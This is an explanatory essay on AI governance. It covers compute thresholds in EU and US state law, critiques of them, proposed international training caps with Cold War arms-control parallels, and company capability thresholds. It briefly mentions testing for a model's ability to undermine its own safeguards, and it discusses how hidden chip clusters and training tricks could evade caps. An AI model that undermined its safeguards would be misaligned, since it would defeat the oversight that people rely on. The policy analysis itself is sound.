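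It is also unclear which operations belong in the total, since developers now use older models to write training data for new ones and keep updating models after release. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research center, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The researchers had little data to work from, and among the companies making models that reason at length before answering, only China's DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training.

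### The rules in December 2026

President Biden set the first major government threshold in October 2023, when he ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of its safety tests. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the American thresholds now in law come from the states.

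| Rule | Training compute | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
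| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | A similar public report, and incident reports within 72 hours |

The 10^23 figure is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The 10^25 figure is in the act itself, which presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities", which put it in the systemic-risk class, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer may also contest the classification, according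 to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The Commission can put a model below 10^25 in the same class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. An annex to the act lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

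California and New York add a revenue test. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted law, requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their assessments of it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a poor guide to what its model can do. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and publish little more than its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

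New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed an amendment finalizing the law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

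The EU also amended its AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone other rules (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)). The 10^25 threshold stayed the same in the consolidated text of 27 July.

### Why start with compute?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They called compute "currently the best tool" for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and developers can estimate the total before training begins, whereas a capability test requires a finished model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check compute without seeing the developer's code or data.

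Heim and Koessler also argued that evading the threshold puts a developer at a disadvantage, because cutting training compute usually produces a worse model. The size of the disadvantage depends on how far above the threshold the developer would have been. Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by three each year. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 could stop at 9.9 × 10^24 and wait about five weeks for better methods to make up the difference. A developer planning 3.8 × 10^25 would have to wait more than a year, which is a very long delay in a competitive industry just to avoid some tests and reports.

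This makes the largest developers unlikely to game the threshold in crude ways, at least while the duties are modest. The incentive to game it would be much stronger if the law prohibited crossing it.

The threshold also appeals to governments because it spares most developers. Training runs of this size cost so much that only well-funded companies attempt them, so a university laboratory or small business seldom has to wonder whether the law covers it. The Commission's guidelines defend the 10^23 threshold on similar grounds, calling compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily.

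The guidelines also correct for some cases the proxy obviously gets wrong. A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. The guidelines also count a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

### Hooker's objections

The most prominent criticism of compute thresholds is "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy", which Sara Hooker published in July 2024, when she led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She therefore called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

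Part of her argument is that more compute reliably makes a language model better at guessing the next token, but nobody could predict how much compute it would need to gain a particular ability, such as finding serious flaws in software. The threshold of 10^25, like McNamara's 25 percent, was a round number that seemed reasonable and was not tied to any such ability.

Hooker also objected that developers can improve a model in ways that add little to the compute total, such as selecting better data or running the model for longer on each answer. She suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. An index might predict risk better, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each measure, and developers would find it harder to know in advance whether they were above the threshold.

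Heim and Koessler agreed with more of this than the titles suggest. They wrote that compute thresholds are "not sufficient" and that regulators should combine them with capability tests or the number of users. The disagreement is about whether to use compute as a rough filter while those other measures improve. For a regulator with a small staff, a rough filter is probably better than none.

### The same ability for less compute

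*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports compute governance, predicted that better hardware and software would gradually make many such measures less effective. Better chips make a given number of operations cheaper, so more developers can afford to reach the threshold. Better software lets a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the model may fall below the threshold.

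Here is what happens to an ability that first requires 10^25 FLOP if the requirement falls threefold a year.

| Years later | Compute needed for the same ability | Position under the EU thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | At the systemic-risk threshold |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose duties only |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | General-purpose duties only |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | Below both |

A threefold yearly fall is close to a published estimate. In "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed after three years is 4.4 × 10^23. Their range for the halving time, five to 14 months, gives results from 6.8 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24, all below the systemic-risk threshold. Their data ended in 2023 and measured how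 well models predicted text, so the rate for a particular dangerous skill today could be quite different.

Developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold applies to more of them every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues thought a compute threshold worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By that standard, the EU's threshold would apply to at least eight times too many models by then.

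The two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading models should raise it as training runs grow. A regulator who worries about a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, should lower it as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 operations after three years to keep the list of covered models short, a developer in the example above could reproduce the original ability with less than 1 percent of the new threshold.

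The laws don't fully settle which purpose they serve. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that it should raise the threshold as those models improve. California defines catastrophic risk by an absolute number of casualties or dollars, so a model can meet the definition without being near the frontier. The state's legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

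A reasonable argument for watching only the developers with the most compute is that they will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so regulators can learn about it from them and prepare before it spreads. But this warning gives regulators no control over the developers who follow, who may have no duty to test for the ability.

Political pressure has so far been mainly for a higher threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the classification. In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory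 threshold a looming test*).

### Copies and modifications

A developer can also save compute by training a small model on the outputs of someone else's large one, a method called distillation. If the small model has 8 billion parameters and learns from 1 trillion tokens, its training takes only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, even if the large model took a thousand times as much. Counting only the small model's training would badly understate the compute behind its abilities.

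The EU guidelines address this by including the original model's compute. A smaller version of a general-purpose model therefore remains a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. An earlier text of New York's bill counted any model made by distilling a frontier model (New York State Senate), but the definitions in the final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, have no such clause. Like California's definitions, they do count any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an existing model.

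Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while 1 percent is 3.8 × 10^23. A person could therefore remove the model's safeguards with a small fraction of the compute that would make them responsible for the modified model.

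The original developer still has its own duties, and a rule that covered every small modification would apply to thousands of harmless projects. But compute is a particularly bad proxy for risk here, because the most dangerous modification may be one of those that use the least compute.

### Compute spent on each answer

Training thresholds also miss the compute used to run a model after training. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this might make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as models above it. He thought this threatened "to break this entire approach".

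Running a model takes little compute compared with training it. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from a 405-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 × 10^14 operations. If a user has the model write 10,000 answers and keeps the best, the total is 8 × 10^18, about one five-millionth of the training compute. A user could therefore make the model far more effective on an important problem without noticeably changing the compute figure the law uses.

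Adding everyone's usage to the training total would not help much. If the same model produced a trillion tokens a day for its customers, the compute used to serve them would exceed its training compute in about seven weeks. The combined figure would mainly reflect how popular the model was. Ord noted that a revised threshold would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. One fix he considered was to keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one for some systems.

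Using more compute per answer doesn't always let a weaker model match a stronger one. Ord pointed out that the gains often level off, and that a model like GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute. In one set of results he reproduced, though, performance kept rising over a 10,000-fold increase. How far a weaker model can catch up seems to depend heavily on the task, and especially on whether someone can recognize a good answer.

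Researchers have largely accepted the objection but kept the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging position that keeps training compute as a first screening and adds separate rules for use. It found that people who propose such rules often ignore the technical means of carrying them out.

### Looking beyond the number

A compute total leaves out some things that affect harm, such as a model's safeguards and its number of users. Two models can take the same number of operations to train even if one has a thousand users and the other a billion. The EU originally meant its AI Act to regulate AI according to its use. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research organization, recounts that lawmakers added the compute thresholds after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. It criticizes these "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" as a departure from the act's technological neutrality.

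One proposed supplement to compute is "reach", the number of people who use a model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the European Commission's research center on how to measure it. Reach would identify a less powerful model that millions of people rely on for medical advice, but it would miss a powerful one that a few criminals use. It therefore works better alongside compute than as a replacement.

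A regulator can leave such factors out of a first filter without committing the McNamara fallacy. Suppose there are 200 general-purpose models, of which 10 could do serious harm, and 20 exceed the threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The regulator can examine those 20 closely, but not all 200. Examining the 12 harmless ones wastes some effort, but should show that they are harmless. The serious problem is the 2 dangerous models among the other 180. A regulator who remembers that such models may exist can look for them by other means, but one who assumes the 180 are safe because they are below the threshold has reached Yankelovich's third step.

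A compute threshold used as a trigger also doesn't need to be as accurate as McNamara's damage criterion did. His 25 percent figure helped determine how many missiles to buy, and no later stage of the process tested whether that level of damage deterred anyone. A compute threshold only determines which models regulators examine first, so a mediocre proxy is tolerable if they do examine those models and can also examine models below the threshold.

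The EU is better placed than the American states both to classify models and to evaluate them. It can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, while the definitions in California and New York include no equivalent power. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

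The second look is still weak in practice. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups complained that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute use and test results. Without that capacity, regulators rely on a developer's own compute estimate to trigger scrutiny and largely on its own evaluations for the findings.

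California will review its definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The law lists five things for its Department of Technology to consider, and three concern how early, how simply and how verifiably someone can tell who is covered. None directly concerns how well compute predicts danger, although the department must also keep the definitions in line with the scientific literature. Ease of measurement is a sensible aim for a legal test, but the reviews could easily focus on it and neglect the harder question of whether compute is a good predictor of danger.

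An internal European Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the same note moved the criteria for systemic risk to the list of work that could wait.

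## Should AI development be capped at a fixed amount of computing?

The European and American laws use training compute as a trigger for extra duties. Some researchers want governments to use it as a ceiling that nobody may exceed. A poor proxy does much more harm as a ceiling than as a trigger. In the earlier example of a regulator with 200 models, the regulator would clear the 12 harmless ones above the threshold after a closer look. A ceiling at the same level would ban them, and nobody would learn that they were harmless because nobody could train them. It would also allow the 2 dangerous models below it.

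*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law article, recommends that every compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Such a mechanism matters even more for a ceiling, since further scrutiny can't correct the errors it causes.

### The main proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of the idea. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP everywhere. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval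 from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Governments would also have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, both accepted it.

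In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training, along with a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. The United States would first tell companies that use American chips to stop any run that might exceed the training limit. Aguirre suggests that chips could later need a new license after each small amount of computing, so a government could switch a model off by withholding the license.

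In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the group's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments take the lead, pausing training and then letting computing grow at a limited rate under tradable permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year, while *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview summary, gives one doubling a year. Over five years, the first limit would allow a 1,024-fold increase and the second a 32-fold increase.

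| Proposal | What it limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A new training run | 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | A cluster outside declared facilities | 16 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | All the training compute behind a model | 10^27 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The speed at which a model runs | 10^20 FLOP per second |
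| AI Futures Project | Production of computing hardware and robots | Fourfold growth a year |

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project chose a moving limit because it expects a permanent pause to fall apart within years or decades. It also thinks a secret project would be more likely to succeed the longer the pause went on.

### How the authors chose the figures

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. The MIRI researchers did not calculate the 10^24 FLOP threshold from an estimate of danger. They would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but a test on a finished model might come too late.

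They started instead from the models of 2025, which they considered not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They set the ceiling somewhat below that, partly to allow for better training methods in the year or two before a treaty could take effect. They called their number a gamble and compared the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance.

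The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP had a better basis than McNamara's 25 percent. People had used models trained with more compute than that without a catastrophe, which was some evidence that the ceiling was safe in 2025. But that evidence soon goes out of date, because training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would be equivalent to a run of between 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP in August 2025. The lower figure is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, and the higher is about six times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

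Aguirre presented his limits as an example. The Llama model used 38 times as much compute as the MIRI draft would permit, but less than 4 percent of what Aguirre would. Aguirre accepts that a cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and mainly wants to prevent runaway superintelligence, while the MIRI researchers also want to stop AI that could automate AI research. Even so, a thousandfold gap between two proposals motivated by concerns this similar suggests that the evidence does little to determine where a cap should be set.

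### Why rivals might prefer a number

The best argument for a countable limit is that rivals can recognize it, even if the number isn't the right one. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can keep to limits they never discussed if the limits are conspicuous. His example was poison gas in the Second World War. Everyone could recognize "no gas" as a line, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. When a government sees its rival cross a clear line, it knows the limit has been broken, and the rival is aware that it knows.

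The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made a related distinction in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what is legal before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, leaves much of that to a judge afterward. Writing a rule takes more work than writing a standard, but applying it takes less.

American legislators have proposed a ban on superintelligence that uses a standard based on what an AI can do. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, names no amount of compute. The ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment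 of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet the first definition, and the developer could answer with a long list of tasks at which they fail. An American court could settle that dispute, but the American and Chinese governments have no court that both would trust, and each would suspect the other of reading the definition to suit itself. Aguirre therefore wants precise definitions for what governments prohibit, and strong institutions to handle the gray areas in what they merely manage.

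Kaplow's argument about cost only modestly supports a ceiling. Suppose a rule costs $50 million to write and $100,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $5 million to write and $2 million a case. The rule becomes cheaper after about 24 cases. Very large training runs are rare enough that the saving might be small. Timing is a stronger reason to prefer a rule, since judging that a model was too dangerous to train is of little use once copies exist.

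Schelling's argument also helps less in picking a number than supporters of a ceiling might like. His conspicuous limits were mostly differences of kind, such as those between nuclear and conventional weapons or between one side of a river and the other. Nothing obvious separates a cap of 10^24 from one of 3 × 10^24. A ban on all new training, or on any run larger than the largest so far, would stand out more. Dividing up permits is harder still, and according to the review of the AI 2040 plan, the plan offers no "Schelling point", or obvious place to settle, for the hardest part of the negotiation.

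### Missile launchers in 1972

The superpowers tried limiting something countable in their interim agreement of May 1972, which froze the number of land-based missile launchers for five years and capped the number on submarines. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, so neither government had to trust the other's figures or admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

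The limit held, and the Soviet Union, which had added 200 or more silos a year in the late 1960s, stopped adding them. The agreement doesn't fully explain the halt, because construction had already slowed by the time the governments signed.

The agreement put no limit on warheads, which satellites could not count inside a missile's nose. The United States was already replacing single-warhead Minutemen with a model that carried three, and it put the new missile in 550 silos, raising their total from 550 warheads to 1,650. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried four, six or more. Both countries had developed multiple warheads before the 1972 freeze, but the freeze made them more attractive because they were now the main legal way to add warheads to a land-based force. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the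 consequences of multiple warheads.

The agreement also shows the risk of leaving a treaty term undefined. It banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two governments never agreed what "heavy" meant. The United States published its own definition. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile much larger than the light one it replaced, and American critics called this cheating.

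Negotiators later found ways to count warheads. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which the United States never ratified, assumed that every missile carried the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on that type. The START treaty of 1991, signed 19 years after the launcher freeze, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and let inspectors look inside missiles.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosion at Hiroshima. The limit was clear, but they argued for more than a decade about how to measure whether a test exceeded it.

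Analysts estimated the yield of a distant test from the magnitude of its seismic waves. The rock beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American one of the same yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the Soviet rock adds 0.3 to the reading, the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 100-kiloton test would then appear to have an illegal yield of 250 kilotons.

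The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with it. That summer each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site with instruments close to the bomb. The treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after it was signed.

Both governments had promised to observe the limit from 31 March 1976, and the United States used the 21 months before that to test several large warheads. After that date, designers could still test large warheads at reduced yield. The American B83 bomb, which entered service in 1983, had a maximum yield of 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. Scher and colleagues, who cite the treaty as a precedent, credit it only with hindering larger warheads "at least somewhat". They also warn that past treaties show such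 arrangements are possible but don't show that they work.

### Where would AI developers turn?

A compute ceiling, like the launcher freeze, limits only what outsiders can count. Developers could still get more ability from each operation through better data and training methods, much as countries could still add warheads to each launcher. The MIRI draft addresses this by also banning research that would advance AI toward superintelligence. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list.

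Developers might also build on existing models. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of these had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the draft would let people keep using them. It limits a run of further training to 10^23 FLOP, but the article that sets the limits doesn't specify whether successive runs on one model add up. If they don't, a developer could make 100 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to need approval, and reach a total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* avoids this problem by counting all the compute behind a model, including that of any larger model that supplied its training data. However, inspectors would then have to reconstruct a model's whole history instead of watching one run.

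Developers could also respond to a cap on training by running models for longer. Aguirre's proposal limits this directly, but the MIRI draft permits it for existing models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, the cap offers little protection. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

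Developers would also have a strong incentive to train as much as possible before the ceiling took effect, just as the American weapons laboratories tested as much as they could before the 1974 treaty's limit began in March 1976. The 21 months between that treaty's signing and its limit would be a very long time in AI.

### Can governments keep lowering the ceiling?

Negotiators could lower the ceiling as training methods improve, so that it always forbids the same abilities. They would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters at the same rate. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips drops to about 5 after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, the limit drops to a single chip in eight months. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible once one consumer graphics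 card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Lowering the cap therefore gains a few years at most unless something else slows the improvement. Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is their main reason for proposing restrictions on research, which they call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They expect the restrictions to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview these people, and governments could protect whistleblowers.

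This weakens the argument from bright lines. "Research that advances toward superintelligence" is a standard, and it leaves room for the disputes that a number was supposed to prevent. The approved list turns part of that standard into a rule, but only for runs large enough to need permission. The interviews would also be much less useful if AI systems did the research. Some employees of AI companies share this concern about automated research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading developers urged Washington to develop the means to "pace" such research by coordinating with other countries, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

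Frequent changes would also make the limit stand out less. Since every lasting change needs both governments' consent, either could block a reduction that hurt its own developers more than the other's.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors should be able to count operations in a declared data center far more accurately than seismologists could measure a distant explosion. Finding undeclared data centers is harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the permitted amount of compute fell. Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

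The MIRI researchers think governments could probably find 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and concede that their own limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. The table uses their estimate that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
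| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |

A cluster that inspectors might well miss could break the MIRI ceiling in less than two weeks. A ceiling of 10^26 would be much easier to enforce. A reader argued in a comment on MIRI's post that the ceiling should depend mainly on what governments can enforce. The researchers agree that this points toward a higher number, but they gave it little weight because they were more worried about setting the ceiling too high.

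A secret project with 1,000 hidden chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in two years, whether the treaty set the ceiling at 10^24 or 10^26. The number of chips it can hide limits how much computing it can do. The height of the ceiling mostly affects developers who obey it, so the case for 10^24 over 10^26 has to rest on the danger from open, legal training runs.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips, because a handful of companies make the essential parts and governments could track each chip from the factory. Existing chips are a bigger worry. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but matched only 15 percent of them to specific buildings. Intelligence agencies and mandatory reporting would improve on that, especially since Epoch looked only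 for large facilities.

A cap might eventually have to account for ordinary computers too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the AI 2040 plan, says that if consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments might need to limit it or redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

### Who would accept the costs?

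Scher and colleagues fairly describe the drawbacks of their agreement. It would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand could accept everything they say about chips and still reject the agreement.

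Proponents of a cap also concede that the political will for one doesn't yet exist. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* questions a proposal to use the two countries' current talks to seek limits on their AI, because that would treat the talks like an arms control negotiation. If a country broke an agreement to cap computing, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI projects. How well that would work against a nuclear power depends on resolve, which can't be measured by counting chips.

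Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that it is still unclear under what conditions governments should relax a limit. The MIRI draft suggests several, including a years-long record of success in making AI safe and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The United States and China would have to agree that developers had met these standards. If only one government were satisfied, the limit would stay unchanged until one of them gave way or left the agreement.

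## Can a test score or a probability show that an AI system is safe enough?

Training compute is only a distant proxy for what a model can do, so AI companies also test their models directly. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network measures the danger much more directly than training compute does. But someone still has to choose the test, decide how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed, and decide what result is too high.

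### What the companies have promised

The leading companies mostly describe their thresholds in words rather than test scores. The examples below come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July and from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Company | Ability that triggers a response | Company's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters on dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model |
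| Anthropic | Replacing all its researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Monitoring of all its AI development, tests of the model's behavior, and a risk report that outsiders review |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
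| OpenAI, "Critical" | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls such thresholds "critical capability levels". The company also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

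OpenAI does use numbers at an early stage. It runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. An internal group then reviews the results, using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and can order deeper studies before making a recommendation to the company's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. Outsiders therefore can't work out from the framework what score would count as High.

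Ease of measurement also affects which abilities get the most attention. OpenAI sets High and Critical levels only for abilities that meet five conditions, one of which is that the company can measure them. Anthropic plans to test for automated research mainly in AI, partly because other fields are harder to assess. OpenAI also keeps a separate list of abilities that need more study, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, so it has not gone past Yankelovich's first step.

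### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's policy began with firmer rules. The first version, in 2023, listed the safeguards required at each level of ability, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't have them ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company said that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

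Anthropic also dropped a numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer that its tests were supposed to leave before a model reached a dangerous level. The company decided that nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to say how large the buffer should be. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were never designed to establish the buffer. Some tests also left out basic ways to improve a model's results, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer.

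By February 2026 the company found it hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That month it rewrote the policy. For future models, it replaced lists of safeguards, which it now considered "overly rigid", with a requirement for a strong argument that the model is safe.

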